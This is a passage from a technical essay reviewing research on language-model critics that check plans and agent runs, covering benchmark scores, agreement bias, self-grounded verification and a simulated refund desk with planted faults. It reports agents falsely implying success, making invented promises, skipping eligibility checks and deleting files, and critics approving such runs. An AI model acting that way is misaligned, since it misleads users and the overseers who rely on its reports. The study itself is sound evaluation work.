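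Removing the rules lowered the score by only five points, but Blocksworld is one of the best-known problems in AI, and the model could recall the rules from the names of the problem and its actions. It couldn't do that for a company's refund procedure, so a critic without the rules would probably do much worse there.

Each removal from the prompt reduced the number of calls because the critic approved more invalid plans, ending the loop when another attempt was needed. About 44% of first plans were invalid under every prompt, so each version of the critic faced roughly the same number of bad plans in the first round.

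Early approval explains only part of the difference between the prompts. The full prompt led to about 2,050 plans beyond the first ones and a net gain of 238 solved problems, or one for every nine extra plans. The weakest prompt led to about 700 extra plans and a net gain of only 14 problems, or one for every 50. This critic's rejections seldom led to a better plan, perhaps because it rejected some valid plans or because its comments were too vague to act on.

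A critic that had only become more skeptical would also have run more rounds, but it would have wasted many of them on plans that were already valid. With the full prompt, the critic rejected more plans, and each rejection led to more improvement on average. Bohnet and colleagues report that false rejections were very rare, and that false acceptances were the most common error and accumulated over the rounds. The three-step instruction therefore seems to have made the critic better at telling valid plans from invalid ones, since it caught more invalid plans without a matching rise in false rejections. They do not report the rates of false acceptance and false rejection for each prompt on a fixed set of plans, which would have confirmed whether this was so.

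The remaining false acceptances reduce performance more on larger problems. The critic's mistakes left the system six points behind the validator with three to five blocks and 13 points behind with three to seven.

The method may also not have been entirely free of external help. Some of the tests gave the critic eight examples of good critiques, and the researchers used a validator to check their verdicts. This mattered little, because the critic did about as well without the examples (79.5%) as with them (79.7%). But the researchers also chose among several prompt templates by trying them on problems that the validator VAL could score. Someone with no validator would have to copy the finished prompt and trust it, or label some plans by hand.

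### What newer models can do

These scores are now old. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 205 planning tasks in their standard form and 152 with disguised names, whereas GPT-4.1 solved 20 in standard form and none with disguised names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without any help, averages about 97% on four sets from PlanBench, including Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 37% on the version of Mystery Blocksworld it was tested on, even with a validator. But these scores are for writing plans, and fewer studies have measured how well the newer models check them.

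The main source on checking is a pair of IBM benchmarks that cover 13 kinds of planning problem. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) asked models yes-or-no questions about sequences of actions, such as whether a sequence can run and whether it reaches the goal. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, was right 90% of the time, and GPT-4o 62%. If the right answer was "yes" about half the time, as the design suggests, discrimination was about 80 points for o1-preview and 23 for GPT-4o. When the models had to choose between four descriptions (an action is malformed, an action can't run, the sequence misses the goal, or the plan is valid), their scores fell to 63% and 54%.

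One test in the same study bears directly on the argument about corrections data. The researchers trained a small model, Granite 8B, on questions and answers from eight of the 13 kinds of problem, including examples of flawed sequences. Its accuracy on yes-or-no validation questions rose from 45% to 100% on those eight, and from 46% to 80% on the five it had not seen, so the skill largely carried over to new rules. Kambhampati and colleagues had said that a model would need training of this sort before anyone could expect sound criticism from it.

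In a later, harder version, *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) took valid plans, replaced one action in each with one that can't run at that point, and asked for the number of the first action that fails. This is close to what a planner needs from a critic.

| Model | First failing action identified | Limit on the length of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1,000 tokens |
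| o1-preview | 26% | 1,000 tokens |
| o1-mini | 78% | 1,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53% | 1,000 tokens |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70% | 4,000 tokens |

The 26% for o1-preview is misleading because 86% of its wrong answers were off by only one step, in either direction. It therefore came within one step of the error about 90% of the time. That would be good enough if the critic only had to give a verdict, but a planner that repairs the wrong step may damage a correct one. The short limits also put models that reason at length at a disadvantage.

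Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave newer models the same 130 questions and let them reason at much greater length, up to 32,768 tokens for some models. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 12B, both small enough to run on a single powerful computer, each found the first failing action in 121 of the 130 cases (93.1%). The worked examples in the prompt demonstrated how to check preconditions and effects in turn, so this was also a form of state tracking. When the models could also analyse their earlier failures and try again, the scores rose to 96.2% for Qwen and 94.6% for Gemma.

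Huang and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the original dispute. They analysed which tasks the same models pass and fail, and found two separate abilities. One covers local checks, such as whether an action can run and what it changes, and includes plan validation. It improved strongly with larger models and with written reasoning. The other covers questions about everything that could ever happen, such as which facts can never become true, and it barely improved with either. Qwen3.5-27B found the broken step 93.1% of the time but could name an action that would never become possible in only 6.9% of cases.

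This split is roughly what the theory of computation would predict. Checking a sequence takes one pass, while the second kind of question may require a search through an enormous number of states. But the match isn't perfect, because listing all the actions available in a given state needs no search, and the same model did so correctly only 39.2% of the time.

For short plans with explicit rules, the evidence now favours Bohnet and colleagues. Kambhampati and colleagues were too pessimistic about whether language models can check plans, but their reasons have held up better than their conclusion. As they predicted, a quick verdict from a model with no special training was unreliable. The improvement came from written reasoning and from training.

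The 93.1% figure is seriously limited as a measure of a critic, though, because every sequence in ACPBench Hard contains an error and the question tells the model so. The test measures how well a model finds an error it knows is there, but not how often it would invent one in a valid plan, so it can't give a false rejection rate or measure discrimination. It also leaves out plans that run without error but miss the goal. Huang and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

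Huang and colleagues also had the models write Python code that encoded the problem and explored its possible states. Accuracy on plan validation fell from 93.1% to 55.4% for Qwen and to 28.5% for Gemma. These attempts usually failed because the model translated the problem into code wrongly or, in Gemma's case, ran out of tokens before writing a program. Exploring the states is a bigger job than checking one plan, so a simpler program might have worked better. Across all the tasks, Qwen's final answer was right whenever its program listed the states correctly.

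### Longer plans

A critic can lose track of the state at any step, so its record of a longer plan is more likely to contain an error. If it handles each step correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, its record of an *n*-step plan is free of errors with probability *q*^*n*. At 99% per step, that probability is 90% for ten steps, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. At 99.9% per step, it is still 82% for 200. These figures overstate how often the verdict will be wrong, because some errors don't change it, as the five-block run showed. Even so, a critic that seems nearly perfect on short plans may be of little use on long ones.

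There is little direct evidence about the effect of plan length. Huang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.11) between plan length and question difficulty for the ability that includes validation. *SokoBench* (2026) tested reasoning models on corridor puzzles, where longer corridors require longer plans. Accuracy was high for short corridors but fell rapidly as they grew, and beyond a certain length the models failed completely. Many got stuck repeating the same action or thought until they ran out of tokens. These models were writing plans, but a critic that has to write out the state after every action could have the same problem. However, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* reports valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729. A model that can write such plans must be able to track a long series of changes, at least in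 some problems.

The kind of rules governing actions may matter as much as the number of steps. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones if every effect of an action always changes something. Blocksworld has this property because the hand can stack a block only on a clear one, so stacking always covers a block that was clear. A model can therefore tell whether a block is clear at a given point by counting the actions that cleared it and those that covered it, without reconstructing every state in between.

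Counting fails when an action may have no effect. Sarrof and colleagues give the example of a bag, where each action either adds a ball of a certain colour or removes all balls of that colour. If an action can add red when red is already there, five additions and one removal could leave the bag with or without red, depending on the order, so the model has to find the last action that involved red. They proved that some problems of this type lie outside the class that transformers can be expected to learn to check at any length, and their experiments with trained networks agreed with the theory.

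Many actions in ordinary software can leave the state unchanged, such as ticking a box that is already ticked or saving a file that hasn't changed. This is another reason to have a critic write down the state after every action, because it then doesn't need to work out which earlier action produced the latest state.

### When nobody has written the rules

The three-step instruction assumes that the critic can look up what each action requires and does. Most agents have no such list, but a critic that follows a run can compare what it expected from an action with what happened. *As Expected?* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.6-Flash, which states the effect it expects before an action and then judges whether the observation matches. The researchers labelled 300 cases by hand.

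When the action failed and changed nothing, the model judged 202 of 232 cases correctly (87%). When the action changed something, the model had to decide whether the change was the intended one, and it was right in only 44 of 68 cases (65%). These accuracies combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether the model was too lenient or too strict.

A fresh observation after every action keeps a critic from building on its own mistakes about the state, an advantage over checking a plan on paper. But 65% on a single step is far below what the newer models achieve on whole plans with written rules, and the hard cases are those where the action seemed to work.

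## Why critics approve failed agent runs, and asking them to state the standard first

When nobody has written down the rules, a critic must decide for itself what a task requires. If a user asks an agent for the least expensive opaque phone case, the agent should compare prices before putting one in the basket, though no list of preconditions includes this step. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested how well language models apply such expectations to agent runs. The models could usually describe how to do a task properly, yet they often approved runs that had skipped the essential steps and failed. To counter this tendency, which they call agreement bias, the researchers have the critic write down how people normally do such a task before it sees what the agent did.

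### The runs and the correct verdicts

The tests covered about 1,300 trajectories from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and discussion sites, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 47% of the web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, succeeded on 22% of the desktop tasks.

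The correct verdicts came from the benchmarks' own checking scripts. On a separate set of runs labeled by people, the original VisualWebArena scripts accepted only 58% of the successful runs. The researchers fixed wrong target items, faulty text comparisons and requirements that were not in the instructions. The corrected scripts accepted 92% of the successful runs and rejected every failed one.

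Each critic saw the whole run as a series of screenshots and actions, without the agent's reasoning. It had to label the run a success, partial success or failure, and the last two counted as rejection. A neutral prompt told the critic not to assume that the work was correct or incorrect, and to give the most weight to the screenshots.

Even with this neutral instruction, every model in the paper's main results approved failed runs at a higher rate than it rejected successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the failed runs and rejected 6% of the successful ones. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did best, catching 78% of the failed runs and rejecting 14% of the successful ones. The paper counts more than 13 model families, but its main results cover 12 models from four companies, with two of the models tested both with and without extended reasoning.

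Critics approved more of the failed runs when the agent was stronger, probably because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. As a critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of web agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 47% of the failures of the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Bias towards its own work probably doesn't explain the gap, because the older Gemini 2.0 Flash also caught fewer of the Gemini 2.5 agent's failures (28%) than of the GPT-4o agent's (42%).

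Long runs were easier to judge than short ones, even though the critic has to track the state through more steps. On the desktop tasks, three critics caught on average 41% of the failures in runs of up to ten steps and 89% in runs of more than 30. Only 2% of those long runs succeeded, and many of the agents made obvious mistakes, such as opening irrelevant programs or deleting files. A test set with many such runs will make a critic look better than it would be at judging a competent agent's work.

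### Reasoning that defends a failed run

One task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the basket and stopped without comparing prices or paying.

The critic reasoned step by step and approved the run. It wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching deodorant and completed all the necessary steps. Nothing in the run supported the first claim, and the second was false because the agent had not gone to the checkout.

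In another case the critic identified the flaw and approved the run anyway. The task was to buy the least expensive red blanket, and the agent added the first search result to its basket. The critic, which had detailed rules for judging web tasks, wrote that the agent's claim to have found the cheapest blanket was misleading because the agent had not compared prices. It then marked the run as a success, on the grounds that the user wanted a red blanket and the agent had added one.

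In the second case, the critic clearly had the information that the task required a price comparison, so more reasoning or more facts may help little unless they change how the critic uses the information it already has.

### Remedies that did little

The researchers tried the usual ways of improving a model's answers. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena. The critic with step-by-step reasoning is the baseline, and the others are modifications of it.

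| Critic | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without reasoning | 44% | 9% | 35 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47% | 10% | 37 points |
| The same, without "partial success" | 36% | 10% | 26 points |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 48% | 8% | 40 points |
| Detailed rules for web tasks | 53% | 17% | 36 points |
| Web search | 44% | 8% | 36 points |
| Extended reasoning | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
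| Extended reasoning and web search | 61% | 27% | 34 points |

Step-by-step reasoning raised discrimination by two points. Extended reasoning, which the model has learned through training, raised it by ten over a plain verdict and was the only clear improvement. With the detailed rules, the critic rejected more of both the successful and the failed runs, but that prompt also included only the last screenshot, so the rules may not be the cause.

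Web search made almost no difference to the ordinary critic. It made the critic with extended reasoning much stricter, raising its catch rate by six points and its false rejection rate by 17, so its discrimination fell by 11 points.

Removing the "partial success" option lowered the catch rate by 11 points and left the false rejection rate unchanged, which suggests that the critic had used this option for questionable runs that it tended not to label as failures. On the desktop tasks, the difference was only two points. Offering a third verdict takes no extra effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit varies.

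Majority voting failed because it makes a critic more consistent, including in its mistakes. The critic's individual verdicts on failed web runs were right 48% of the time on average, but some runs were easier to judge than others. Suppose a critic has a 60% chance of judging one failed run correctly and a 40% chance of judging another correctly. With nine independent votes, the chance of a correct majority rises to 73% for the first run and falls to 27% for the second.

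The researchers also tried 28 ways of asking for the verdict, including numerical scores, lists of true-or-false statements and confidence levels, and they reordered and reworded the criteria. The critics' answers stayed near the favourable end of every scale and rarely expressed uncertainty, even when "uncertain" was one of the choices.

### Writing the standard before reading the run

Andrade and colleagues call their remedy self-grounded verification. It takes two separate calls to a model:

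1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but not the run. It describes how people typically accomplish such tasks on the web or on a computer.
2. The model receives the task, the full run and its own description, and judges the run. The prompt warns that parts of the description may be wrong or irrelevant, and tells the critic to use it selectively.

For the deodorant task, the description included opening the right category, sorting by price, checking the packaging, adding the product to the basket and paying. With this description in its prompt, the critic pointed out that the agent had not sorted the results by price or checked the packaging. Its verdict was partial success, which counted as a rejection.

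The next table gives results for ten of the 14 configurations, with both benchmarks combined. "Plain" means the standard critic, and "two-step" means self-grounded verification.

| Model | Plain: catch rate | Plain: false rejection | Plain: discrimination | Two-step: catch rate | Two-step: false rejection | Two-step: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 4% | 30 | 51% | 10% | 41 |
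| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 8% | 36 | 54% | 11% | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 4% | 36 | 65% | 8% | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 7% | 44 | 70% | 11% | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 6% | 49 | 76% | 12% | 64 |
| GPT-5 nano, extended reasoning | 65% | 16% | 49 | 73% | 18% | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 10% | 54 | 78% | 13% | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 64% | 8% | 56 | 78% | 11% | 67 |
| o4-mini, extended reasoning | 71% | 12% | 59 | 82% | 14% | 68 |
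| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 78% | 14% | 64 | 87% | 15% | 72 |

Discrimination rose by 6 to 21 points in all 14 configurations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64 points with the two-step method and no extended reasoning, compared with 56 points with extended reasoning alone.

A further experiment on VisualWebArena shows that writing the description in a separate call from the verdict matters more than the description itself. The researchers first showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the run and asked it to write both in a single response. They then split the same instructions into two calls, and finally gave the first call its own prompt.

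| Procedure | Accuracy | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the run | 65% | 47% | 10% | 37 points |
| Describe the task and judge the run in one response | 66% | 49% | 10% | 39 points |
| The same instructions in two calls | 74% | 67% | 15% | 52 points |
| Two calls, with a special prompt for the first | 76% | 71% | 16% | 55 points |

A critic that can already see the run tends to write a standard that fits what the agent did. If the agent never sorted by price, the critic may leave sorting out of the usual steps and so find nothing missing. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research report the same problem in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. When one call both wrote the scoring criteria and applied them, the model tailored the criteria to the agent's behaviour. Their system now writes the criteria from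 the task alone. They don't report the effect of this change separately, so the paper supports the explanation but adds no quantitative evidence.

The first step does not need a strong model. Discrimination was still 51 points when the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the descriptions, and 49 when the researchers added random noise to them. Web search in the first step didn't help, which suggests that the model already had enough information about these everyday tasks. The best result, 58 points, came from giving the critic three descriptions by models from three different companies.

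These experiments didn't include a control with a description of an unrelated task, so it's possible that any list of requirements would make the critic look harder for omissions. Still, the single-response version also contained a list of requirements, and it gained almost nothing.

### Better judgment or a higher bar?

The false rejection rate rose in 13 of the 14 configurations, so the method might only make a critic stricter. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, the catch rate rose from 47% to 71% and the false rejection rate from 10% to 16%. In a set of 910 runs, that means catching about 116 more failures and wrongly rejecting about 26 more successes.

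A critic that became stricter at random would do far worse. To raise its catch rate from 47% to 71%, it would have to reject a random 45% of the runs it had previously approved. This would raise its false rejection rate to 51% and reduce its discrimination from 37 to 20 points.

A sensible developer who wanted a stricter critic would instead ask it for a score and reject the runs with the lowest scores. Andrade and colleagues tested this by recalibrating the critic's scores, fitting the adjustment on 605 of the web runs and testing it on the other 305.

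In the first experiment, the critic rated its confidence in each run from 1 to 10. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to convert each score into a probability of success, and chose the cut-off that discriminated best on the 605 runs. This raised discrimination on the test runs only from 29 to 32 points. The critic had given about three quarters of the runs a score at the top of the scale, and no cut-off can separate runs with the same score. When the critic wrote its standard first and used the same scale, discrimination was 46 points.

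AUC (area under the curve) helps distinguish a better critic from a better cut-off. It is the chance that the critic gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a recalibration that preserves the order can't change it. In this experiment, AUC was 65% before and after Platt scaling, which preserves the order, and 74% with the two-step method.

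In the second experiment, the critic judged each run eight times, and its score was the share of verdicts that approved the run.

| Critic | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one verdict | 41% | 8% | 33 points | 67% |
| Plain, majority of eight | 40% | 7% | 33 points | 66% |
| Plain, recalibrated share of eight | 68% | 23% | 45 points | 73% |
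| Two-step, one verdict | 71% | 16% | 55 points | 76% |
| Two-step, recalibrated share of eight | 78% | 21% | 57 points | 83% |

The AUC figures here, 66% before recalibration and 73% after, almost certainly describe different scores, because recalibration alone can't raise AUC if the scores are the same. The uncalibrated figures seem to use only the final yes-or-no verdict. For such verdicts, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which in the first row is the average of 41% and 92%, or 66.5%, and this matches the reported figure. The recalibrated figures seem to use the share of votes, which distinguishes an 8–0 approval from a 5–3 one, while a majority vote treats them the same. The gain came from this extra information. The paper also reports an AUC of 75% for the same recalibrated scores with two other cut-offs, which is inconsistent with the 73% because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

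The rows may also describe different runs. The plain critic's results are for the 305 test runs, where its catch rate is 41%, compared with 47% on all 910 runs. But the figures for the two-step critic with one verdict may come from the full set, because they match its results on all 910 runs on every measure the researchers give. With only 305 runs, each discrimination figure also has a margin of error of about ten points. Both problems make the two-step critic's ten-point lead over the recalibrated plain critic less certain.

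Comparing the two recalibrated rows avoids most of these problems, because both use shares of eight votes. Writing the standard first raised AUC from 73% (or 75%) to 83% and discrimination from 45 to 57 points. Changing the cut-off cannot raise AUC, so the method seems to improve the critic's judgment as well as make it stricter. Recalibration needs hundreds of runs with known outcomes and eight verdicts on each new run, while the two-step method needs one extra call and no labels.

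Whether some of the added false rejections are really errors depends on how success is defined. In one run, the agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes. It searched, clicked on the first result and bought it, and the benchmark's script accepted the purchase. The two-step critic rejected the run because the agent hadn't checked that the print was the cheapest. The purchase would satisfy a customer, but a developer choosing good examples to train another agent might discard the run, because buying the first result will often get the wrong product.

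Asking a critic to state the standard first carries a risk, because the usual steps it describes may include some the user didn't ask for. A critic that treats every usual step as compulsory will reject a valid shortcut. Rosset and colleagues found that models writing scoring criteria often add requirements that the task never stated, and that these "phantom criteria" penalise agents that did what the user wanted.

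### Using the verdicts to help an agent

Andrade and colleagues also had the critic supervise agents on VisualWebArena. Whenever an agent declared its task finished, the critic read the run. If the critic judged the task incomplete, it gave the agent written feedback and the agent continued.

| Agent | VisualWebArena: tasks completed | Tokens used, relative to the agent alone | OSWorld: tasks completed |
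|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 45% | 1.0 | 22% |
| With the plain critic | 46% | 1.5 | 24% |
| With the two-step critic | 54% | 2.2 | 27% |

The plain critic helped little because it approved so many of the failed runs, which gave the agent no reason to continue. On OSWorld the critic checked every five steps, since the agent could do irreversible damage before it stopped. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model, gained less on VisualWebArena, completing 36% of the tasks alone, 36% with the plain critic and 40% with the two-step critic.

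False rejections did little harm in this setting. The two-step critic wrongly rejected a correct run on 7.4% of the web tasks, but the agent still finished correctly on most of these (6.6% of all the web tasks) and failed on the rest (0.8%). By comparison, the critic's feedback turned failures into successes on about 10% of the tasks. After a wrong rejection, an agent can check its work and give the same answer again. In one run, the agent correctly reported a boat's engine hours, but the critic's feedback was to search for the boat properly. The agent did so and gave the same answer, and the next feedback was to open the listing. The agent opened it, gave the answer a third time and passed.

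Strictness caused harm when the agent couldn't recover. One request allowed an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent's first answer was correct, but the critic insisted on the cheapest option across both states. The agent couldn't get back to the Ohio listings, ran out of steps and failed the task. Correct feedback wasn't always enough either. In another run, the critic rightly told the agent to calculate shipping costs before writing a review, but the agent responded with a series of mistakes and never recovered.

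The agent also retried each web task after reflecting on its previous attempt and the critic's verdict. With perfect verdicts, taken from the checking scripts, its success rate rose by up to 21 points after three rounds. With the two-step critic, which was better than the plain critic at telling successful runs from failed ones, the rate rose by up to ten points, about half as much. The plain critic's gain soon levelled off near zero.

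A test with a simulated robot arm had results in the same direction, but it was too small to rely on. The robot had to insert a hook into a base and hang a tool on it. In 50 trials per condition, it completed both parts 12 times (24%) without a critic, 8 times (16%) with the plain critic and 16 times (32%) with the two-step critic.

### Possible causes

These experiments tested remedies, so they give only indirect evidence about causes. Andrade and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is training on human ratings. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement, so a model may learn to agree when it should object. This would explain why models from several companies share the tendency. The obvious test would be to compare models before and after such training, but the researchers did not do this.

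Their second suggestion is that a model doesn't always use what it knows when it needs to. A model can describe how to find the cheapest product when asked directly, but may not apply that knowledge while reading a run in which the agent did something else. The failure of the single-response version fits this idea well. It also fits the first suggestion, because a model that writes its standard before seeing the run has no run to agree with.

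Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, propose a different cause, that critics rely too much on the agent's own account. Their critics read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and the verdicts depended much more on this text than on which screenshots the critics saw. If a failed run ends with a confident claim of success, the critic may believe it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash approved about half of the failed web runs in the earlier study, where critics never saw the agent's reasoning. Those critics did see the agent declare the task finished, and even that might have influenced them.

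Some errors happen because the critic misreads the screen, and a description of the usual steps won't help with those. The two-step critic still approved a run in which the agent had miscounted the objects in a picture, because the critic miscounted them too. In another run, it overlooked that the agent had posted a comment in the wrong place.

### Newer critics

The strongest model Andrade and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and better models have since appeared. Sun and colleagues tested 27 critics on 1,019 human-labeled runs, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. They also selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones that the human annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of the 284 were failures.

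| Critic | All runs: catch rate | All runs: false rejection | All runs: discrimination | Hard runs: catch rate | Hard runs: false rejection | Hard runs: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 3% | 66 points | 17% | 9% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 27% | 65 points | 77% | 70% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 8% | 80 points | 68% | 34% | 34 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 9% | 80 points | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

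GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were equally poor at telling successful hard runs from failed ones, and neither did much better than chance. They made opposite mistakes, because GPT-4o approved about 85% of the runs and GPT-5.2 rejected about 75%. The two strongest critics did far better. They were about as likely to reject a successful hard run as to approve a failed one, so their verdicts no longer leaned towards approval. Most of their mistakes were still approvals of failed runs, because 70% of the hard runs had failed.

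Sun and colleagues write that approving incomplete work was every critic's main error. By their own rates, that isn't true of GPT-5.2, which wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and wrongly approved about 45 failed ones. Most of the 27 models do show this tendency, especially the smaller and older ones.

Rosset and colleagues saw the same strictness when they put GPT-5.2 into two existing systems for judging web agents and tested them on 140 runs with human labels. In the first system, GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o. The catch rate rose from 55% to 90% and the false rejection rate from 24% to 44%, so discrimination improved from 31 to 46 points. In the second, it replaced o4-mini. The catch rate rose from 78% to 93%, but the false rejection rate rose more, from 33% to 57%, so discrimination fell from 45 to 36 points.

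Critics were even more reluctant to approve runs in a test from November 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared several general-purpose language models on 292 expert-labeled web runs, 32% of which had succeeded. The models rejected between 35% and 65% of the successful runs. When they approved a run, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, which implies that none approved more than about 9% of the failures. The models saw only the agent's steps with shortened reasoning and a shortened text version of the final page, without screenshots, so they may have rejected many successful runs because the text they saw didn't include the proof of success.

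## Choosing which evidence the critic reads and what it is told to check

A critic can't use evidence it was never shown, whatever its prompt says, and it may not use all the evidence it has. Its designer therefore has to choose both what it reads and what it is told to check. Most experiments change both at once, so it is hard to tell which choice mattered. Mohammadi varied them separately, using a simulated support desk where every faulty run has a correct counterpart.

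### A refund without an eligibility check

The desk handles refund requests for an online shop. Under its written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the order is eligible. The agent must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and reply to the customer. The agent has tools for these steps, but the refund tool doesn't enforce the procedure and will pay even if nobody has checked eligibility.

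Suppose the agent skips the check on an order that qualifies for a full refund. The customer gets the right amount and the same message they would have received if the agent had done the check. Someone who reads only the request and the reply can't tell that a step is missing. On another order, skipping the check could lead the agent to refund too much.

Mohammadi produced such cases in bulk by writing a script that handles every request correctly, then changing one step of a run and replaying it so that the tools responded to the changed action. This gave 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Each faulty run was made from a clean run, called its parent. Paired discrimination is the catch rate minus the share of those parents that the critic rejects.

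The main critic was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, used in two versions. The reply-only version read the request and the reply and judged whether the reply resolved the request. The step-checking version read the whole run and compared each step with the procedure.

| Planted fault | Reply | Reply-only: catch rate | Reply-only: paired discrimination | Step-checking: catch rate | Step-checking: paired discrimination |
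|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Unchanged | 34% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Asks for the policy on an invented product | Unchanged | 34% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | Unchanged | 74% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | Unchanged | 76% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
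| Stops before resolving the case | Changed | 100% | 66 points | 96% | 96 points |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Changed | 50% | 16 points | 18% | 18 points |

### How a critic can catch 76% of faults it cannot see

Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only critic receives the same text for the faulty run as for its clean parent. Its verdicts on the two can differ only by chance, as would those of any model that saw only the reply. Yet it rejected between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs.

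The critic had rejected the clean runs from which these faulty runs were made just as often. It rejected 33 of the 100 clean runs, although it was instructed not to treat being unable to see the steps as evidence of failure. The rejections depended on the type of case: 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 requests for orders already refunded, and none of the other 50. Mohammadi could plant a skipped check or a wrong amount only where a refund was due, and those were mostly types of case in which the critic often rejected clean runs too. Policy faults could occur in any type of case, so the critic caught a smaller share of them.

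When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model, the catch rates on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination was still zero, so the critic could not detect these faults with either version. A developer who tracked only the catch rate would have wrongly concluded that the critic had become much worse at detecting them.

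Sorting the faults by their consequences doesn't solve this problem. The reply-only critic rejected 84% of the runs that ended in the wrong outcome and 45% of those that still ended correctly, which makes it look good at spotting serious faults. Subtracting the rejection rates for the parent runs leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, all of which come from the two faults that change the reply.

### What the step-checking critic missed

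The step-checking critic rejected all 200 runs whose fault left the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its actual false rejection rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Whenever it caught a fault other than an early stop, it also named the right step.

The critic did badly on invented promises. Mohammadi had added one of four sentences to an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The critic caught the sentence about a 10-euro voucher all 8 times, but caught the added sentence in only one of the 42 runs with the other three. In one run, the reply included a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which no tool response had mentioned. The critic went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and approved the run with 92% confidence.

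The prompt included the rule that a reply may assert only what the observations support. According to a keyword search, the critic mentioned the reply in 39 of its 41 explanations for these misses, and in 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. So the critic had the rule and the evidence but rarely applied the rule to the evidence. A separate call that looks for a tool response supporting each claim in the reply would be an obvious remedy, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

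### Separating the evidence from the instruction

The two versions of the critic differed in both the evidence they read and the task they were given. Mohammadi therefore published predictions and then tested all four combinations of evidence and task on the same model. This test added 41 clean runs so that it included the clean parent of every faulty run.

| What the critic read | What it had to do | Clean runs rejected | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed |
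|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 points | 46 points |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −1 point | 49 points |
| Whole run | Judge the reply | 0% | 69 points | 60 points |
| Whole run | Check each step | 0% | 100 points | 53 points |

Most of the improvement came from letting the critic read the whole run. Its discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged rose from 0 to 69 points, even though it was still told to judge the reply. Telling it to check each step raised this to 100 points, but the same instruction didn't help when the critic couldn't see the steps.

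The two instructions gave similar results on faults that change the reply, and differed only on faults in looking up the policy. When the critic saw the whole run and was told to judge the reply, it caught all 100 runs in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of 50 runs in which the agent requested the policy for an invented product, and 6 of 50 in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy. Telling the critic to check each step made it catch all of these without rejecting any clean runs, so the instruction improved its judgment rather than making it stricter.

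### A smaller critic and a panel of three

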